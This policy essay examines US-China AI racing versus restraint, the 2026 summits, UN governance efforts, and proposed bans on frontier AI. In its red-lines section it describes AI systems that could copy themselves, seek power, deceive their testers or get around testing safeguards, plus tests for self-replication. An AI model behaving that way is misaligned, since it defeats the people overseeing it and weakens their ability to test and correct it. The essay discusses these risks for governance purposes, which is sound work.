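The risk of losing control of AI gives even a clear favourite a reason to stop racing. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of winning, and that winning is worth 50 and losing is worth −200. Racing is then worth 25, so the country should race. But if there is also a 5% chance that the race ends with an AI system nobody controls, which is worth −1,000 to each country, racing is worth 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −26. The favourite should then prefer a truce, provided the truce removes that danger. If the chance is one in a thousand, racing is worth about 24 and the favourite should continue. Much of the disagreement over whether national interest favours restraint or staying ahead depends on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

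Governments could also agree to stop competing for the lead in AI without limiting what anyone builds. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory with a chief executive from each country, equal control, and an equal split of the tax revenue. The laboratory would have to stay the best in the world to reassure both governments that neither is racing in secret. Inspectors could then concentrate on the most powerful systems, which will presumably need large and conspicuous computing facilities. This arrangement might well preserve the balance of power, but a laboratory that must stay ahead of all others is still racing, and it could lose control of what it builds as easily as a company could.

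Martin and Kelly's restraint on frontier development targets that danger more directly. In their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case depends on this verification. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is under limits too. He thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without any trust between the two governments.

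### The stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, object to the word "race". They say that racers compete for something that they cannot both enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models differ on both counts. A developer can exclude people from a model, as OpenAI did when it cut off its Chinese users, and one person's use need not leave less for others, as with DeepSeek's openly released models, which anyone can run. This makes AI models club goods, which Babic and Wong associate with the stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

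In the stag hunt parable, hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. A hunter who expects the others to stay does best to stay too, because a share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would gain by deserting even if the others stayed. The stag hunters need confidence in one another more than they need fines for deserting, because without that confidence each will sensibly go after a rabbit.

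It is doubtful that AI development is a stag hunt just because everyone can share a model. In a stag hunt, no one gains by deserting the others, but the first country to own a model may gain an advantage that can't be shared, such as military superiority, even if other countries can run the same model.

The parable fits some of the problem very well, though. For Babic and Wong, the stag includes avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Neither government gains anything by mistaking an accident for an attack, and each benefits from a telephone line for reporting accidents as long as the other answers it. The parable fits less well when governments are deciding whether to build the more powerful military system first, because the one that deserts the hunt may do very well.

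They also think selling American chips gives Washington leverage, because the customers come to depend on American technology. Their example was President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China for a 25% fee. Eleven months later the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, but Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", so the policy was giving Washington very little leverage.

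### The case for a lead

The opposing view starts from the premise that the first country to develop general AI smarter than people may dominate the world, possibly forever, and that the loser can hope at best to be dominated rather than destroyed. Goldstein and Salib state this premise before attacking the conclusion drawn from it. On that premise, coming second in AI is worth nothing, and the country that wins also wins at everything else it competes for.

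Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the White House website, which carried its summary of Trump's Asian trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), put "Lead the World in SI" first in its list of top priorities. ("SI" is the administration's new name for AI.)

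The first reason to stay ahead is that Chinese companies could catch up if American companies stopped for a year. Americans would then face the same dangers from models their government had less influence over. AsiaOne reports that Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because a company with the better model can find and repair weaknesses in its country's software before an attacker with a worse model finds them.

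Distrust also gives the United States a reason to stay ahead. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' most advanced AI in "industrial-scale" operations. A government that believes this will expect China to break a promise to hold back. It will also worry that a foreign inspector with enough access to confirm a limit could copy the model. And it may suspect that the promise would restrict Americans more than the Chinese, since a secret project is probably harder to hide in a country with a free press and engineers who talk about their work.

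The third is the harm a delay would do. Slower AI development means later medicines and slower economic growth, and those losses are far easier to foresee than a catastrophe that may never happen. The truce argument does not fully resolve this. A country need not beat its rival to benefit from AI, but if the two agree to slow down, both get the benefits later, and some patients will die before new medicines arrive.

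Trump's resistance to a slowdown follows from these priorities. At the September summit, he agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, he also rejected global regulation of AI, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

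### Could one country protect everybody?

Supporters of staying ahead can draw on Olson's idea of a "privileged" group, in which one member has enough at stake to supply a public good alone. A country far ahead in AI might be that member. If its developers were a year ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. Its companies could also find flaws in widely used software and share the fixes with everyone, including rivals. Neither step would require a treaty or inspections of Chinese data centres.

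Staying ahead works best for safety work that follows the best-shot rule, such as repairing software. It does little about a careless developer in another country, whose model may escape its operators or help a criminal no matter how cautious the leader is. By Bessent's own account, the United States is ahead and attackers are already using Chinese models. The lead may help Americans repel such attacks, but it has not stopped Chinese developers from supplying the models.

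A lead makes caution possible but not likely, because the leader would also have to be willing to use up its lead. A government that wanted a twelve-month lead because it thought losing would be a disaster is unlikely to use six of those months for testing, and it will be least willing when its rival is close behind.

Olson's large country does the small ones no harm when it pays for the common good, but a country that dominated AI could dictate to others on trade, territory or anything else. Other countries therefore have reason to spend heavily on catching up, and their extra haste could cancel out the safety that the leader supplied. Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The shortage of orders for the H200 and Bessent's explanation that China is trying to build its own "chip stack"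 both fit that account. But Babic and Wong quote Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as arguing that export controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. Both may be right, since controls can hold a rival back for some years and also push it to do without American suppliers. Once it can do without them, Washington will have lost one of the few things it could withhold from a country that ignored safety.

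Any agreement to slow down raises a similar problem, because it could lock in the current ranking of countries. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a "pacing" deal, which deliberately limits how fast AI advances, if the deal puts it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. But if a deal let China draw level, the United States would lose the lead that the administration regards as its main protection. The two views therefore differ partly over who would be ahead when the slowdown began.

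### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They first agreed on specific arrangements for AI by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September. China published its account as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight. The White House issued its own fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews quoted the AI passages from both governments in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they match almost clause for clause. The last row of the table compares what Bessent and Xi said about human control in November.

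| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| What it is for | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
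| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" (Bessent) | AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) |

One of the few important differences between the two governments' September accounts is what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Berkowitz reports, while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. In that sense, an "SI incident" would exclude most accidents with today's models. The administration uses it to mean AI in general, so the two texts are compatible, but a later agreement to limit "super intelligence" would have to define the term. After Shenzhen, Trump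 said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Both September texts name "risks" as a common concern, along with incidents serious enough for one government to contact the other, but neither lists the risks. The Chinese readout of the talks was slightly more specific. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Always under human control'*. Berkowitz points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers during a test. The texts don't settle whether Washington would have to call Beijing, how soon, or how much it would have to disclose.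 They also give no date by which the channel must be working.

That result is modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which may matter as much for AI accidents as the AI clause.

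In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent made the dialogue sound more substantial than the September texts had. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", neither of which the texts mention. He also said that "our interests will not always coincide", and ChinaTechNews observed in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres from which Chinese customers rent computing power.

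At the Shenzhen talks, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is a Chinese account, not a joint text, and the remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but Xinhua's account contains nothing about military AI.

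Bessent's and Xi's statements overlap less than they seem to. A commercial model that escaped its developer's control would violate Xi's principle but not Bessent's. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets in five seconds would meet Bessent's standard of being "involved", but it is debatable whether the officer was in control. Bessent also gave the agreement two scopes in one interview, first "any military decisions" and then "major" military actions and operations. A drone's choice of a single target is a military decision but probably not a major operation.

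Both governments say that people should stay in command of AI, and this is the clearest shared interest in the year's statements. It is compatible with both restraint and staying ahead, because a country can promise to keep a human in the loop without giving up a lead. Bessent made much the same point when he separated the military understanding from the competition for AI supremacy. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and they plan to hold a fourth meeting in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

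### What each view asks for

Advocates of mutual restraint want a world without uncontrolled AI, which is a global public good, and a stable balance between the great powers. Goldstein and Salib's truce is mostly about the second. The administration seeks a national advantage, and two countries cannot both be ahead. Other countries may gain some protection from that advantage, but only as a by-product and at the leading country's discretion.

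Restraint requires two suppliers to act together, because carelessness by either may waste the other's care, whereas staying ahead requires only one government and its companies. Both views leave other countries with very little to do, although Babic and Wong expect medium-sized powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India to gain some bargaining power from their energy, specialised applications or engineers.

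The administration has a clearer first step than supporters of restraint do. It can tighten chip controls and refuse new limits on its own companies, and it has been doing both. Supporters of restraint have not agreed on where to start, and their proposals include a joint laboratory, audited limits and agreed brakes on AI development. The incident channel is much smaller than any of these, but both governments have accepted it, and it should be clear within a year whether they have set it up.

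Each country needs some way to check the other's most advanced work to detect whether the other has broken an agreement on mutual restraint. A policy of staying ahead involves no such agreement, so it requires only good intelligence about the rival's models. Bad intelligence would be dangerous, however, because a government that overestimates its rival will cut corners to keep up.

If one country breaks a truce, the obvious penalty is that the other starts racing again. But if the danger is an uncontrolled system, racing again also endangers the country imposing the penalty, so a country considering a breach may doubt that the penalty would follow. If the United States relies on staying ahead instead, there is no agreement to break, and China would mainly lose access to American chips by defying Washington. Chinese buyers were already ordering those chips in small numbers.

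## The view that access to AI and a say in its rules come first

About 190 other countries would have to live with the result of either a truce between Washington and Beijing or an American lead. Many of them want access to AI and a say in its rules instead. In July 2026 Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that takes joint positions with China at the United Nations, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group of 77 (2026) asked for training, money, technology and a part in shaping the rules, and devoted one paragraph near the end to safety.

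China's government and parts of the UN system hold that the good to be shared is AI's benefits and a say in governing it, with safety as one part. IT-Online (2026) reported that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, wanted it to start "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", with safety by design and human oversight.

### Who owns the computers and who writes the rules

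The United States, China and the European Union have over half of the world's most powerful data centres, and more than 150 countries have none, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). In the same figures, American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Use is even more lopsided, with American models drawing about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to a RAND analysis that Third World Network cites.

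Few countries take part in writing the rules, either. According to the UN's advisory body, only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all of seven prominent AI governance initiatives by 2024, and 118 had joined none. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses these figures to argue for a system centred on the UN. Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led that report, and most of its contributors came from Chinese companies and universities.

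The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of dependence on foreign AI, some of it trained on those countries' own national data. Postcolonial critics of the industry compare this to colonial trade, in which a colony sold raw cotton and bought back cloth, while the profit and know-how stayed with the mill. A country that rents a model its own records helped to train is in a similar position. Unlike a colony that has sold its cotton, however, the country still has its data and could train its own model if it had the computers and engineers. This is why the Group of 77 asks for the capacity to develop and adapt AI as well as permission to use it.

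### Few create the danger and everyone bears it

Suppose two of ten countries develop advanced AI. Each programme is worth 50 to the country that runs it and exposes all ten countries to an expected loss of 4 (the chance of a catastrophe times the damage it would do).

| | Gain from own programme | Expected loss from both | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 developers | 50 | 8 | +42 |
| Each of the 8 others | 0 | 8 | −8 |
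| All ten together | 100 | 80 | +20 |

The world as a whole comes out ahead, but eight countries are worse off, and nobody consulted them. If the two developers gave each of the eight 9, the eight would each be 1 ahead and the developers would each keep 6, so everyone would gain. Sharing AI's benefits is then compensation for a risk the developers imposed rather than charity.

A weakness of the payment is that it does not reduce the danger. In the same example, safer development that cut the loss from each programme from 4 to 1 would be worth 6 to every country, including the developers. Payment also cannot compensate anyone if a catastrophe leaves no survivors.

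Uniform duties raise a different problem of fairness. If every developer had to spend $20 million on testing before a release, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a newcomer with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The World Internet Conference's contributors complain that developed countries write the standards first, which makes entry more expensive for latecomers. They may be right about the effect even where nobody intended it. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so an exemption for newcomers would have to depend on what their models can do.

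### Different duties for different states

The usual answer is a principle from climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share the duty to protect the climate, but those that did more to cause the problem, and have more means to solve it, must do more. The World Internet Conference's report contains a version for AI in which states' duties would vary with their development, technological capacity and ability to govern. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise.

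A frontier state hosts companies that train the most capable models, and an importing state uses models from elsewhere. Their duties might divide like this:

| Task | Frontier state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Require independent tests before release | No duty to repeat them, but a right to see the results |
| Incidents | Warn other states quickly | Keep a contact point and report what happens locally |
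| Misuse | Make developers secure their models and block dangerous uses | Investigate and prosecute misuse at home |
| Money | Pay into a common fund and lend experts | Build up its own inspectors, with help |
| Change of status | Keep these duties while frontier training continues | Take on the frontier duties if such training begins there |

The last row is there because countries can change places faster in AI than in climate policy, where past emissions still count. Wealth is also a poor guide to AI capability. Luxembourg is rich and trains no frontier models, while China sides with the developing countries and trains some of the best. The report names both level of development and technological capacity as yardsticks for assigning duties. China could ask for lighter duties under the first but would have the heaviest, alongside the United States, under the second. No American government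 is likely to accept the first for China, so a workable agreement would probably have to attach the heavier duties to the activity, such as training a model above a certain capability, wherever it takes place.

### China's plans

China's official position, as worded in the Global AI Governance Initiative, gives development and security equal weight. Xi proposed the initiative in 2023, and China (2025) later submitted it to a UN commission. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

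Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, with the stated aim of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same audience that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

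Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is an average of 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77. These places would help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but they would not change who builds the models.

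The Chinese texts cover safety more than their critics sometimes acknowledge. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, has fifteen points, four of them on security. In those four, the chair asks leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, and governments to keep AI under human control and set up emergency mechanisms "on a global scale". The other eleven cover subjects such as energy, jobs, trade, open-source software and cultural diversity.

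The World Internet Conference's report is bolder. It proposes a "People-Centered and AI for Good" consensus, arguing that in most countries a government's legitimacy depends partly on protecting human dignity, welfare and safety. That is probably true, but it means the phrase commits governments to little, because those that want to race ahead with AI and those that want to halt it could all endorse it. The report also argues that a gap in any one country's regulation could endanger every country, which is the weakest-link rule, and it calls for states to be able to suspend hazardous research jointly, cut off its funding or stop a dangerous deployment. The United States and China agreed to nothing nearly as strong in 2026. Much would depend on who could order a suspension, since most of the developers it would stop are American or Chinese.

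### Two days in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, assesses the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss AI governance. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, doesn't negotiate, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, digital divides, human rights and open-source development.

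The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. The Group of 77 welcomed it as confirmation that computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated, and that AI may deepen inequality unless poorer countries get sustained investment. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, stressed a different danger, telling UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

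A third member, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, linked the two concerns. He told the Geneva meeting that uneven access to computers and frontier models leaves countries in the Global South without enough capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Regulators have to be able to run a model to test it. This is the best argument for treating access as part of safety, though it supports access for testers more clearly than access for everyone.

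The Dialogue's first session took place on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries by the count that CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, as one of the session chairs recalled the next day in a United Nations transcript. The meeting's main product was a summary, which its co-chairs released two months later. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

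- AI holds great promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries can benefit, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

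None of the four mentions frontier models, loss of control or catastrophe, so none reflects Guterres's request. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars who read the national statements, found little in them about where states should deal with risks to peace and security. Participants differed on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked in their own statements and the Group of 77 did not. The article concluded that universal access was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments.

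### Washington offers access without a vote

The United States rejected this approach before the Dialogue first met. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN that Washington would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to object at the launch. Kratsios repeated this position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy would hold back AI adoption (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

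Kratsios also offered partner countries the American AI Exports Program, under which they would build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes new loans and a technology branch of the Peace Corps to go with it. A country that wants a better hospital system next year may find this more useful than a UN declaration, but the program gives it no say in AI's rules. The Geneva and Shanghai meetings promised both access and a say, with the UN at the centre, whereas Washington treats access as something a supplier sells to a customer.

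### Does catastrophe drop off the agenda?

Critics of the access-first view worry that a forum with seven themes and two days will spend little time on the worst outcomes. The Geneva meeting supports that worry so far. The Group of 77 said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, so the process could fully meet that test while the chance of a catastrophe rose. A universal forum also struggles to get past the "lowest common denominator", as de Mooij puts it in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments can all support protecting children and training officials, but limits on frontier training would divide them.

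The second complaint is that the agenda suits Beijing. Just Security describes China's 2025 action plan as part of an effort to present the country as a champion of cooperation, in contrast to American export controls. Those controls are a recurring theme. The World Internet Conference's contributors blame them for weakening global cooperation, and the Shanghai chair's statement calls for stable AI supply chains. If fairness required the United States to sell advanced chips to everyone, China would probably be the largest buyer, because it has the companies and data centres to use them. A poor country with an unreliable electricity supply would gain much less.

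But self-interest does not make an argument wrong, and Washington has its own commercial reasons for exporting AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* makes a similar point about an earlier summit in Johannesburg. It acknowledges some truth in calling the summit a win for China, but argues that "focusing solely on China misses the bigger story", which is that other countries want these things too.

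Defenders of the wider agenda reply that most states will not back rules that offer them nothing. A state that imports AI and joins a safety agreement has to pay for inspectors and perhaps give up a cheap model that fails the tests. If those costs come to 2 units and the added safety from its own compliance is worth only 1, it will not join. It would join if membership also gave it access to computing power worth 3. The usual precedent is the ozone treaty, which pays poorer countries to comply.

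How much the importing states' cooperation matters depends on the danger. Very few countries could host a frontier training run, so an agreement to limit such runs could start without the other 150. To prevent misuse, however, it is worth making concessions to win the importing states' cooperation, because anyone can run an openly released model almost anywhere, and criminals will look for the country with the weakest police.

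But using access to AI as an incentive for safety conflicts with the justice argument. An incentive works only if the frontier states can withhold it from a country that ignores safety, and they cannot justly withhold access that is a right or compensation they owe. A possible compromise would give every country the means to test and regulate AI, without conditions, and reserve the most powerful computers and models for countries that follow the rules.

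### Easy to begin, hard to enforce

People who hold this view put access to AI and a say in its rules first, and neither is a pure public good. AI's benefits are mostly club goods, since people can be excluded from them. A say in the rules is rival, because each new vote reduces the weight of the others. Preventing a catastrophe is still a public good, but they treat it as one aim among many.

The suppliers are the few states and companies with computers, money and skilled staff to share. Before the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, they could start by paying into a fund for training regulators in poorer countries. The Group of 77 has already asked for voluntary financing, and money spent on people who can test models would serve both development and safety.

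Other governments could easily see whether the money arrived and the courses took place, though delivery may still be slow. The UN-backed Broadband Commission has campaigned for internet access since 2010, and a quarter of the world's people remain offline, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. Breaches of the frontier states' safety duties would be much harder to detect, and universal membership does not open data centres to inspection.

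A country that broke the rules would lose very little. The World Internet Conference's contributors suggest publicly rating each country's compliance so that a breach damages its reputation. The United States has rejected global governance of AI outright, and Axios (2025) foresaw that it might have no part in agreements on how to handle a future AI disaster as a result. A government that opposes such agreements is unlikely to see that as a loss.

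## The view that some systems and uses should be forbidden to everyone

Supporters of bans define the common good as everyone refraining from certain systems and uses. For example, they want no army to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and no company to build an AI system that people cannot switch off. A prohibition can bind every state equally, because even a country without a data centre can promise not to do something. The access-first view depends on a few states sharing computers, money and experts that most others lack.

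### From five red lines to one prohibition

An influential early list of such bans came from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and British government officials. They proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

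1. No system should be able to copy itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
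5. No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because tests are unreliable if the model can deceive the tester. The signatories called the list incomplete and set no deadline, but they wanted governments to start registering large models and training runs immediately. They also wanted tests for each line to be ready before any system had a real chance of crossing it.

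In September 2025, signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The campaign now lists over 300 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

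The organisers offer examples of red lines but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. To attract signatures, they wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead of extinction. They explained in the online discussion *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* that early feedback suggested policymakers and the public would find this wording more concrete.

A month later, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposed a single, much larger ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", using the word as researchers do, not as the White House does. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.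 Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories.

### What governments did by December 2026

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing red lines when the scientists presented them, though that account comes from the organisation behind the dialogues. Later in 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, a red line between rivals that was not among the five from Beijing.

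Less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it demands. Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the Geneva dialogue in July, IISD reports, but they are not among the co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement.

In September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that they had recently seen capable AI systems get around testing safeguards and exploit vulnerabilities. By the next day 21 countries and the European Commission had joined (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The appeal's supporters want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

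Nine governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies went a little further in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes promises to share test results, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing any system that people could not shut down. The Paris signatories turned this idea into a duty to install a shutdown mechanism, and they banned no system or use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

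The US government chose self-regulation. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the companies' September accord as "morally binding". The prohibition on superintelligence is even less likely to win American support, since the White House lists leading the world in "SI" as its first priority.

Guterres has since asked for a slower process. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and again asked for talks on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For frontier models,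 he repeated his Geneva request for common baselines. Diplomats can discuss a ban more easily when the subject is a weapon, probably because they have banned weapons before.

### Banning a behaviour and banning a system

The Global Call's organisers divide red lines into bans on certain uses of AI by people and bans on certain actions by AI systems. A ban on building superintelligence fits neither category.

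| | Ban on a use | Ban on a behaviour | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | A model that can copy itself without permission | Any system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Who must hold back | Whoever uses the model | Its developer | Developers, chip owners and some researchers |
| When a breach shows | When someone does it | In a test or an incident | Ideally before the system exists |
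| What stays legal | The same model for other purposes | Any model that passes | Weaker models |
| When it ends | Never | Never | When the stated conditions hold |

The Beijing lines alone would allow a company to build a superintelligence that did not seek power, deceive its makers or cross any of the other lines. People who trust testers to catch a dangerous model before release have little reason to forbid superintelligence altogether. But if a superintelligence could outwit its testers, the danger would already exist by the time testing began, so people who expect this will want nobody to build one.

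Each kind of ban needs a good deal of work before it becomes a rule. A treaty that adopted the first Beijing line, for example, would forbid developers and operators of registered frontier models to train or run a model that can copy itself without approval. An inspector could put the model in a sealed network, leave it a password as a careless operator might, and see whether it starts a second copy on another machine. An unauthorised copy running in the real world would also be evidence of a breach.

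Even here, "able to" is ambiguous, because it depends on where the model runs. A model that cannot copy its weights when it has no access to them might manage it on a badly protected server. The rule would therefore have to cover the operator's security as well as the model's training. If a developer published the weights of a capable model, anyone could remove the protection, so publication might also have to count as a breach.

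For superintelligence, the most detailed rule is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bound developers, owners of AI chips and some researchers. Since nobody can inspect a system that does not exist yet, the draft restricts the ingredients:

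- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By the same estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on more efficient ways of building general AI.

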